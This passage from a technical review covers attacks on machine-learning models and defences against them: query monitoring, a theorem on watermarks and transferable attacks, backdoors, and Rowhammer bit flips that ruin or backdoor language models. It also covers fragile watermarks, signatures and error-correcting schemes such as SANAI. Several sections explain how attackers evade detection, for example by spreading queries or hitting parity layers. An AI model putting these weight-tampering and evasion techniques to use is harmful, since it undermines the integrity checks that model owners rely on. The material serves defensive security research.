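Quiring and colleagues then applied a defence from watermarking to machine learning. The defender answers each query but also checks the recent sequence of queries for signs of a search, such as many inputs very close to the decision boundary. If it finds them, it can block the user or return misleading answers. The researchers used this defence to protect decision trees from model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, and report that it blocked recent attacks of this type.

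Quiring and colleagues adapted another defence from machine learning for use in watermarking. Attackers often send a watermark detector images too distorted to be worth keeping, so the defence adds a model of plausible images, and the detector returns correct results only for images that fit it. The researchers report that this countered an attack that searches for the detector's decision boundary.

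Monitoring queries works only if the attacker has to send them to the defender. In the trapdoor tests, the attacker had a copy of the model and could search it privately. An attacker might also spread the queries over many accounts so that no single account shows a suspicious sequence.

Watermarking researchers had earlier tried making a detector's answers random near the boundary, but others showed that an attacker could work with a substitute boundary instead. Selecting neurons at random for the trapdoor check is a similar idea, so it may have a similar weakness.

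### Three possibilities for every classification task

Quiring and colleagues attacked watermarks hidden in images. An owner can also watermark a classifier by preparing test inputs that copies of it misclassify in unusual ways. The owner can use these inputs to identify a copied model, and a fragile watermark to detect changes to the model's weights.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every learnable classification task with two labels has at least one of three things. In the definitions, $\epsilon$ is the error rate allowed on ordinary inputs, and all inputs arrive in batches.

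| | What someone can build | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | An accurate classifier and a batch of test inputs | Anyone with limited computing power who has the classifier gets more than $2\epsilon$ of the batch wrong and cannot tell it from an ordinary one. Someone with more computing power can train a separate model and answer well. |
| Adversarial defence | An accurate classifier and an alarm | Ordinary batches pass. If an attacker with limited computing power sends a batch, either the classifier gets at most $7\epsilon$ of it wrong or the alarm goes off. |
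| Transferable attack | A batch of inputs | Every defender with the same computing power gets more than $2\epsilon$ of it wrong, whatever model they train, and cannot tell it from an ordinary batch. |

The proof uses a game in which Alice supplies a classifier and a batch of inputs. Bob receives the classifier with either Alice's batch or an ordinary one, labels the inputs and says whether he suspects a test. He wins on Alice's batch if he labels it accurately or suspects a test, and on an ordinary batch if he labels it accurately without suspecting a test. There are finitely many programs of a given size, so both players have a best strategy, which may involve choosing among programs at random.

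If Bob's best strategy wins often enough, it provides a defence. The defender trains a classifier, runs Bob's strategy on each incoming batch, and raises an alarm if Bob suspects a test or if his labels differ from the classifier's on more than $3\epsilon$ of the inputs. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1%, the classifier mislabels about 1% of an ordinary batch and Bob at most 2%, so they disagree on at most about 3%. If an attacker raises the classifier's error rate above 7% while Bob's stays at or below 2%, they disagree on more than 5% of the inputs, which triggers the alarm.

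If Bob does not win often enough, Alice can produce batches that he can neither label reliably nor recognise. These batches are a watermark if someone with more computing power can label them accurately, and a transferable attack if nobody with that much power can.

An optimal strategy may mix a huge number of programs, but choosing at random from a short list works almost as well. A program that combines those on the list is roughly the square of the size of one of them. Głuch and colleagues derive from this a rule of thumb that if a defence exists against an attacker with a computing budget of $T$, a budget of about $T^2$ is enough to build one.

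### A task with a transferable attack

Głuch and colleagues also construct a task with a transferable attack. A hidden line through the centre of a circle divides its points into two classes. Half of the inputs are encrypted with a method that allows computation without decryption, and the model must return encrypted answers for these.

With $\epsilon = 1\%$ again, the attacker learns roughly where the line is from about 100 examples, picks points very close to it and encrypts them. A defender with about 10,000 units of computing power can get its overall error rate down to about 0.1% at best, but those errors are concentrated near the line, so it gets about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points wrong. The attacker's points make up half of the batch, so the error rate on the batch is about 5%, well over the limit of 2%. Because all encrypted points look alike, the defender cannot see that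 the attacker's points lie near the line.

The main theorem covers tasks with one correct label, so the example falls slightly outside it, because an encrypted answer has many correct forms. Głuch and colleagues also show that any task with a transferable attack must be hard in a cryptographic sense. Simpler tasks, meaning those with a low VC dimension, have defences even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the possible rules can label in every combination. For lines through the centre of a circle, it is 2. Some tasks with a low VC dimension also have a watermark, so the three possibilities can overlap.

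### What the theorem leaves open for real models

The guarantees are weak. In the formal version, a defence only has to pass an ordinary batch with probability 13/24 (54%) and may miss an attack with probability 11/24 (46%), where a coin toss would give 50% for both. A transferable attack only has to cause too many errors one time in eight, and it still counts as undetectable if a detector flags its batches up to 40 percentage points more often than ordinary ones.

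The proof also appears to have a gap. The theorem states that defenders with the full computing budget cannot recognise a transferable attack, but the proof establishes this only for defenders with roughly the square root of that budget.

The definition of a defence is a poor fit for some uses of image classifiers. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and batches of 100 images, it allows the classifier to get seven wrong without raising an alarm, but someone attacking a self-driving car may need it to misread only one stop sign. The attacker in the theorem also has no perturbation budget, so they can send any input.

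The theorem doesn't tell a developer which of the three possibilities applies to a given set of photographs, or how to build it. A defence that needs the square of the attacker's compute would also be impractical if the attacker had enough compute to train a large model. Głuch and colleagues suggest that the failure of a defence with that much compute is evidence that a transferable attack exists. The failure of one particular method, such as a trapdoor, is only slight evidence, because a different method with the same compute might succeed.

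## Watermarks that show when a model's weights have been changed

Nearly every attacker discussed so far changes a model's inputs. An attacker who can change the model itself can choose in advance which inputs it will get wrong, without searching for adversarial examples. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are learned in training, and changing them can change the network's answers.

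Restrictions on the input are also less useful if an attacker can change the weights. In the four-feature detector from the opening section, moving the second feature by 0.2 shifted the score by 0.2. If an attacker changes that feature's weight from −1 to −4, the same move shifts the score by 0.8. The attacker then no longer needs to change the other features, which may still be immutable.

### What an attacker gains

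A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the BadNets demonstration, a classifier labeled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign carried a special mark. An attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning the model (continuing its training) on ordinary images mixed with a few that have the trigger and the wrong label. The trapdoors in the previous section are backdoors that the defender plants.

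Testing a model's accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal a backdoor. In *DeepiSign*, Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021) added backdoors to several image classifiers without lowering their accuracy. Other malicious fine-tuning is easier to notice. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that make a model misclassify one class of input, either as any other class or as one the attacker chooses.

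An attacker might replace the model's file while someone downloads it, or change the copy on a server. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the company hosting a model may also compress it to reduce the load on its servers. Customers would then get answers from a version of the model that its owner never approved.

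### Flipped bits in memory

Some attackers can change a model's weights without having permission to write to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, in which the first bit sets the sign. The weight 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit turns it into 4, but flipping the first turns it into −123.

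Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, attacked eight language models by repeatedly computing which bit would do the most harm and flipping it. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. All eight models normally score well below 100, but passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. They also cite attacks that ruined a Llama 3 model with three flips, added a backdoor with one, and changed which tools an agent used.

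The effect of a flipped bit depends on which weight it is in, as well as on which bit of that weight it is. A layer of a network multiplies each incoming value by a weight, so an error in the weight changes the output more when the incoming value is large. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, most incoming values lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel reached about 6. A weight error of 0.5 changes the output by at most 0.1 on an ordinary channel, but by about 3 on the channel with the large value. Liu and Chen traced failures caused by a single flipped bit to weights on this channel.

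### Marks that survive and marks that break

Researchers first put watermarks in neural networks in 2017, to prove ownership. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) explain in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* that an ownership mark has to survive fine-tuning, compression and the removal of weights, since a thief would try all three. This makes it a poor test for tampering, because an attacker who adds a backdoor by fine-tuning may leave the mark intact.

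A fragile watermark should break when a model's weights are changed. In *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compare ownership marks to a lock and fragile marks to an alarm. They set three conditions for a fragile mark: it must not noticeably harm the model's performance, the owner must be able to read it before any attack, and any alteration to the model must damage or remove it.

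The third condition can be too strict, because an owner may want to compress a model without the change being flagged as tampering. The survey describes "semi-fragile" marks that tolerate light compression but detect backdoors, though it notes that it is hard to choose settings that separate harmless changes from malicious ones.

Checking some fragile marks requires access to the weights. Others can be checked using only the model's answers to chosen inputs, so they suit a model on somebody else's server.

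### Check bits inside the weights

A common format stores each weight in 32 bits. The last bits barely affect the weight's value, so an owner can replace them with information for checking the other bits. The 2023 method of Gao and colleagues divides the 32 bits as follows.

| Number of bits | Use |
|---|---|
| 11 | The most important part of the weight: its sign, its scale and the first two bits of its fraction |
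| 1 | An adjustable bit |
| 11 | A check on this weight and its neighbour |
| 9 | A check on this weight alone |

The paper gives the neighbour check as eight bits, but it would need eleven to fill the 32 bits and match the size of the part it has to restore.

A secret key shuffles the weights of a layer into a ring, so an attacker without the key doesn't know which weights are neighbours. The neighbour check combines the important bits of the previous weight, those of the current weight and the key by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, using four bits instead of eleven, if the previous weight has 1011, the current weight 0110 and the key 0001, the stored check is 1100. If an attacker overwrites the previous weight, the owner can XOR 1100 with 0110 and 0001 to recover 1011.

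This restores only the important bits. If the owner fills the rest with zeros, the repaired weight is at most a fifth too small.

The owner also uses the nine-bit check to identify which of the two neighbours is damaged. Gao and colleagues compute it by dividing the number formed by the first 23 bits by 512 and taking the remainder. Taken literally, that remainder is the last nine of the 23 bits, so flipping the sign wouldn't change it. The neighbour check would still show that something was wrong, but not which weight to repair. A proper hash, which the paper allows as an alternative, would avoid this.

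In the tests, an attacker replaced randomly chosen weights in a network's first layer with random values. The method restored the accuracy of the larger networks when the attacker changed fewer than 20% of these weights. It worked much worse beyond that point, presumably because more of the damaged weights had damaged neighbours.

Writing so many check bits lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a deep image classifier, from 73.93% to 58.27%. Using the adjustable bit to move some weights in the direction that reduced errors then raised accuracy to 74.01%. The procedure kept an adjustment only if accuracy improved on the test images, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

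DeepiSign, a 2021 method by Abuadbba and colleagues, applies a wavelet transform, which separates a layer's weights into broad patterns and fine detail. It hides a secret message and a hash of that message (a short code computed from it) in the fine detail, at positions determined by a key, and then converts the result back into weights. The verifier extracts the message and the hash and checks whether they still match.

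Hiding two bits per value did not change accuracy on any of three datasets, and hiding three lowered it by 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points. Fine-tuning a marked model left 46% to 71% of the hidden bits wrong, about as many as random guessing would give.

Fine-tuning is easy to detect because it changes weights throughout the network. DeepiSign hides about 8,000 bits in each layer, using about 4,000 values, while one layer of the tested network has 1.18 million weights. It leaves the broad patterns in the weights unmarked, so an attacker who changed only those patterns could probably leave the hidden message intact, even without the key.

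### Inputs that react to small changes

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't read its weights. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee proposed sending the model specially chosen inputs whose outputs change strongly when the weights do. Let $f(w, x)$ be the model's output for input $x$ with weights $w$. If someone changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the new output is approximately

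$$f(w + \Delta w,\, x) \approx f(w, x) + \frac{\partial f(w,x)}{\partial w}\cdot \Delta w.$$

The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$ in advance, so the best choice is an input that makes the derivative large:

$$\max_{x}\ \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(w,x)}{\partial w} \right\rVert \quad \text{with } x \text{ a valid input}.$$

Software can find such an input by changing a starting input step by step, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. The owner records the original model's outputs and later compares them with those of the model on the server.

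Suppose a model has weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ and computes the score $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where both inputs must lie between 0 and 1. The model labels the input "yes" if the score is above zero. An attacker lowers $w_1$ from 2 to 1.95.

| Test input | Length of derivative | Score before | Score after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.100 | 0.095 | yes | yes |
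| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.000 | 0.950 | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0.99) | 1.11 | 0.010 | −0.015 | yes | no |

The input (1, 1) has the largest derivative, and its score shifts ten times as far as that of (0.1, 0.1), so it is a good choice if the server returns scores. If the server returns only labels, (0.5, 0.99) is the only input in the table that reveals the change.

A small change $\Delta w$ to a model's weights $w$ stays hidden if $\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\cdot \Delta w = 0$ for every test input, where $f$ is the model's output. The condition for hiding false readings from protected meters on an electricity grid has the same form, with meters in place of test inputs. The owner would need as many independent outputs as there are weights to rule out every hidden change, and large networks have millions or billions of weights.

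An ordinary backdoor is unlikely to satisfy the condition by chance. An attacker who has the test inputs could try to satisfy it, for example by adding them to the fine-tuning data with their original outputs. The owner therefore has to keep unused test inputs secret.

### Test inputs beside a decision boundary

Many services return only labels, so later methods placed their test inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change to the weights can change the label. Researchers call a set of these inputs a trigger set, although the inputs are used to test for tampering, not to set off a backdoor.

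Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, trained a second network to generate the test images. It was trained to make images that the model would label according to a secret list, but for which several labels would have almost equal probability. The setting $a$ controlled the importance of the second goal.

When an attacker fine-tuned the last layer of a ResNet-18 network, an average of 44% of the generated images changed label with $a = 100$, and 74% with $a = 800$. With $a = 1$, no label changed, so the owner would have missed the attack. The model kept its accuracy of 91.2% because the method doesn't change the weights. An earlier method that retrained the model to recognise its test images lowered accuracy to 90.3%.

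The generated images looked like noise, which a dishonest host could filter out or pass to an untouched copy of the model. The 2023 method of Yin and colleagues starts from ordinary training images and changes them in many tiny steps to reduce

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$ and $n$ is the number of labels. With two labels, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $D = 0.16$, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.0025. For the most detailed images in the tests, the changes were barely visible.

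The researchers added random noise to all the weights to find the smallest change the method could detect. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001.

| Images | Number of labels | Prepared images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 82 | 0.00 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 70 | 0.05 |
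| Natural photographs (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 22 | 1.47 |

One changed label is enough to count as tampering. If each photograph's label had an independent 22% chance of changing, testing ten photographs would detect the noise 92% of the time. This sensitivity could also cause false alarms, because an intact model may round numbers slightly differently on different hardware. An owner should test for this before accusing a host.

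An input on one side of a boundary may also fail to reveal a change that moves the boundary away from it. If the attacker in the two-weight example raises the first weight to 2.05, the score of (0.5, 0.99) rises to 0.035 and its label stays the same. The score of (0.49, 0.99), just across the boundary, rises from −0.01 to 0.0145, which changes its label and reveals the attack.

*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of test images that lie just either side of the model's decision boundary. To make a pair, the method brings an image close to the boundary, favouring areas where the model's final outputs are large. It then moves the image across in very small steps and keeps the versions from just before and just after the crossing. When there are many labels, an extra layer built from a customer's key combines them into two groups. Each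 customer therefore has different test images, so a leak from one need not expose the others. The layer uses the scores for all the labels, so the server would have to return them.

The researchers then added a backdoor with ten trigger images. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which at least one label changed.

| Images | Number of labels | Best earlier method | Pairs across the boundary |
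|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 86.1 | 99.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 74.9 | 92.6 |
| Flowers | 102 | 48.5 | 99.2 |

Fewer than 4% of ordinary images changed label. The new pairs were not always better than an earlier method, however. After the gentlest fine-tuning of the traffic-sign model, they detected the change 51% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier method. An owner who can send several pairs may not need the improvement, because five independent pairs that each detect the backdoor 48.5% of the time would together detect it 96% of the time. The new pairs are more useful when the host charges for every query.

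A network that produces images has no labels or boundaries, so Robinette and colleagues train it to add a chosen pattern, such as a white patch, to its output when the input contains a trigger. If later changes to the weights spoil the pattern, the owner knows that someone has altered the network. The method is a backdoor that the owner installs. Unlike the boundary methods, it requires extra training, which could affect ordinary outputs.

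### Comparison with a hash or digital signature

If a user can read the weight file, a digital signature is a better test than a watermark. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. The owner signs the code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing doesn't change the weights, so it can't reduce accuracy, and the check detects changes far smaller than the noise in the 2023 test.

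Abuadbba and colleagues object that a separate signature can be lost or removed, and that a device needs secure storage for the signatures of all its models. But a user can refuse any model without a signature. DeepiSign also needs storage for its secret key, whereas the public key used to check a signature doesn't have to be secret.

A hash has drawbacks. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey that editing a comment in the file changes the hash even though the model works as before. Converting the file to another format has the same effect. A single hash doesn't show which weights changed, although an owner could hash each layer separately to find which layers changed. No hash contains enough information to restore the original weights, so the user needs a clean copy.

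The most important drawback of hashing is that it can't verify which model a remote host is running. A dishonest host can keep the original file, send its hash to anyone who asks, and answer customers with a different model. Sending test inputs checks the model that actually answers, provided the host doesn't recognise them.

A valid signature also leaves three openings for an attacker.

- **An old version.** Suppose the owner fixes a weakness and signs version 2. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so an attacker can put it back. This resembles the replay of genuine sensor readings. The user's software has to know which version is current, for example from a signed list with an expiry date.
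- **A leaked key.** Anyone with the private key can sign a model with a backdoor. The owner has to withdraw the key, and every user has to learn of the withdrawal before accepting another model.
- **A compromised verifier.** An attacker who controls the computer that checks the signature can make it accept any file, or change the weights after the check.

A signature also can't expose a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner signed the file. Fragile watermarks have the same limitation, because they only show whether the model has changed since the owner marked it.

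### Error correction for language models

Checking the file on disk can't detect bits that flip once the model is in memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) repairs such flips with an error-correcting code. The code adds parity bits, which are computed from the data and can be used to find and reverse a limited number of errors. SANAI hides these bits among the weights, so the model needs no extra memory.

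1. The owner measures which layers suffer most from flipped bits and selects those for protection.
2. In the setting for language models, SANAI groups the protected weights by twelves and takes the top four bits of each, 48 bits in all. It computes 88 parity bits, enough to correct up to 12 errors.
3. It hides the parity bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, using a secret key.
4. The key can also determine which weights form a group, so that neighbouring weights end up in different groups.
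5. When the model loads its weights, SANAI extracts the parity bits and repairs the protected ones.

Given the numbers in the second step, SANAI is guaranteed to correct every error from an attacker who flips only sign bits, the most damaging kind, however many groups the attacker damages. Such an attacker can cause at most one error per weight, and therefore at most 12 per group.

On Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, an attack called AttentionBreaker used 26 bit flips to raise perplexity from 17.65 to 11,935. SANAI restored the original value, and it also undid more than a million flips in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A less conspicuous attack, SilentStriker, keeps a model's text fluent but makes its answers worse. With 160 flips, it lowered the same Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 70% to 37%, and SANAI again restored the original score.

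In 20 trials with SilentStriker on Qwen2-0.5B, each with between 1 and 100 bit flips, SANAI detected every attack and restored every bit. There were no false alarms. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, so the guarantee for sign bits is stronger evidence where it applies.

To overload a group, an attacker must cause at least 13 errors in it, which means flipping two bits in at least one weight. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the grouping would need about 600 errors on Qwen2-0.5B to match the damage that 26 flips did without the defence. That estimate assumes that neighbouring weights share a group. When the key scattered neighbouring weights across groups and the attacker didn't have the key, no group received more than three errors, and SANAI restored the model at every error count tested, up to 1,300. An attacker with the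 key could still overload groups.

These results depend on Rahaman and colleagues' assumption that errors occur in the protected layers and that the layers holding the parity bits stay intact. An attacker who knows the design could flip bits in both sets of layers. The tests also leave out the matrices that turn words into numbers and back, which an attacker might be able to reach.

SANAI can't protect every layer, because the parity bits need space. If each protected weight has $K$ protected bits and each remaining weight can hold five parity bits, the largest share of the model that SANAI can protect this way is

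$$\rho^* = \frac{5 \times 48}{5 \times 48 + 88K}.$$

This gives the paper's limit of about 48% for $K = 3$, but only about 41% for the four bits SANAI protects in language models. SANAI can go somewhat further by storing parity inside the protected layers, though errors can damage it there. In tests that stored some of the parity this way, randomly flipping 6% of the bits lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 77.9% to 51.9%.

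Damage to unprotected layers can still ruin the model. In a test on ResNet-18 with 10% of the model protected, SANAI corrected every error in the protected layers after 500 flips, but accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was only 1.5%. The choice of layers also matters. When Rahaman and colleagues chose layers by the size of their weights, they missed the small layers that attacks on language models target, and the models failed as if undefended.

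SANAI also isn't good at detecting backdoors. Its parity bits survived ten rounds of gentle fine-tuning on image classifiers without error. This helps an owner who wants to update a model, but an attacker could probably add a backdoor in the same way without changing the top bits that SANAI checks.

### Making each flip less harmful

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen propose, doesn't look for flipped bits. It spreads the unusually large values in a network over many channels, so that no single weight multiplies all of one. If $X$ holds the incoming values and $W$ the weights, the method chooses a rotation $Q$ and uses

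$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W).$$

The result is the same apart from rounding. With two channels, the values (6, 0) become (4.24, 4.24). Spreading the 6 over 2,048 channels leaves about 0.13 in each, so a weight error of 0.5 changes the output by 0.07 instead of 3. Parts of different large values can still add up in one channel, so Liu and Chen don't claim a limit for every input.

When the same attack was repeated on the eight rotated models, OPT-125M reached a perplexity of 100 at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th. The other six were still below that limit after 100 flips. Most of this benefit comes from rotation in general, since QuaRot, an earlier rotation method designed for compressing models, also kept five of the eight below the limit for all 100 flips.

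An attacker who knew the rotation could still reproduce a particular one-bit failure, but needed thousands of bit flips to do it. The defence slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% on four tested models and text generation by up to 10%. It protects only the weights of the main layers, and it works only if the attacker cannot change the stored description of the rotation.

We can't tell which defence is stronger by comparing SANAI's 600 errors with the 79 or more flips here, because they come from different attacks and different measures of damage. SANAI can restore the exact weights, but it needs a secret key and intact parity bits. Rotated Robustness needs neither, but the damage stays in the model and can accumulate.

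Liu and Chen also tested RADAR, a 2021 defence that checks groups of weights and sets any damaged group to zero. When three in every 10,000 bits were flipped at random, the models with RADAR failed in all 1,000 trials, while the undefended ones failed in at most 3.4%. RADAR correctly flagged the damaged groups, but there were so many that setting them to zero erased much of the model.

### What "protecting" a model means

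Several of these papers describe their method as protecting a model. The protection depends on how the attacker changes it.

| Defence | Backdoor added to a downloaded file | Different model on a remote server | Bits flipped in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the file | Detected | Not detected | Not detected, unless software keeps checking the memory |
| Test inputs beside a boundary | Usually detected | Usually detected, unless the host recognises the test | Detected at the next test if a label changes |
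| SANAI | May go unnoticed | Not detected | Repaired in protected layers, up to a limit |
| Rotated Robustness | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected, but less harmful |

None of the four stops an attacker from writing to the weights. Preventing that requires access controls on the file and the server, and memory that resists Rowhammer. A test that runs once a day may give an attacker almost a day to use a backdoor before anyone notices. If a company runs a model on its own machines, checking a signature each time the model loads and keeping a clean copy to restore from are a better first defence than a fragile watermark. Test inputs are more useful when somebody else runs the model, because the customer can't inspect the file or the memory.
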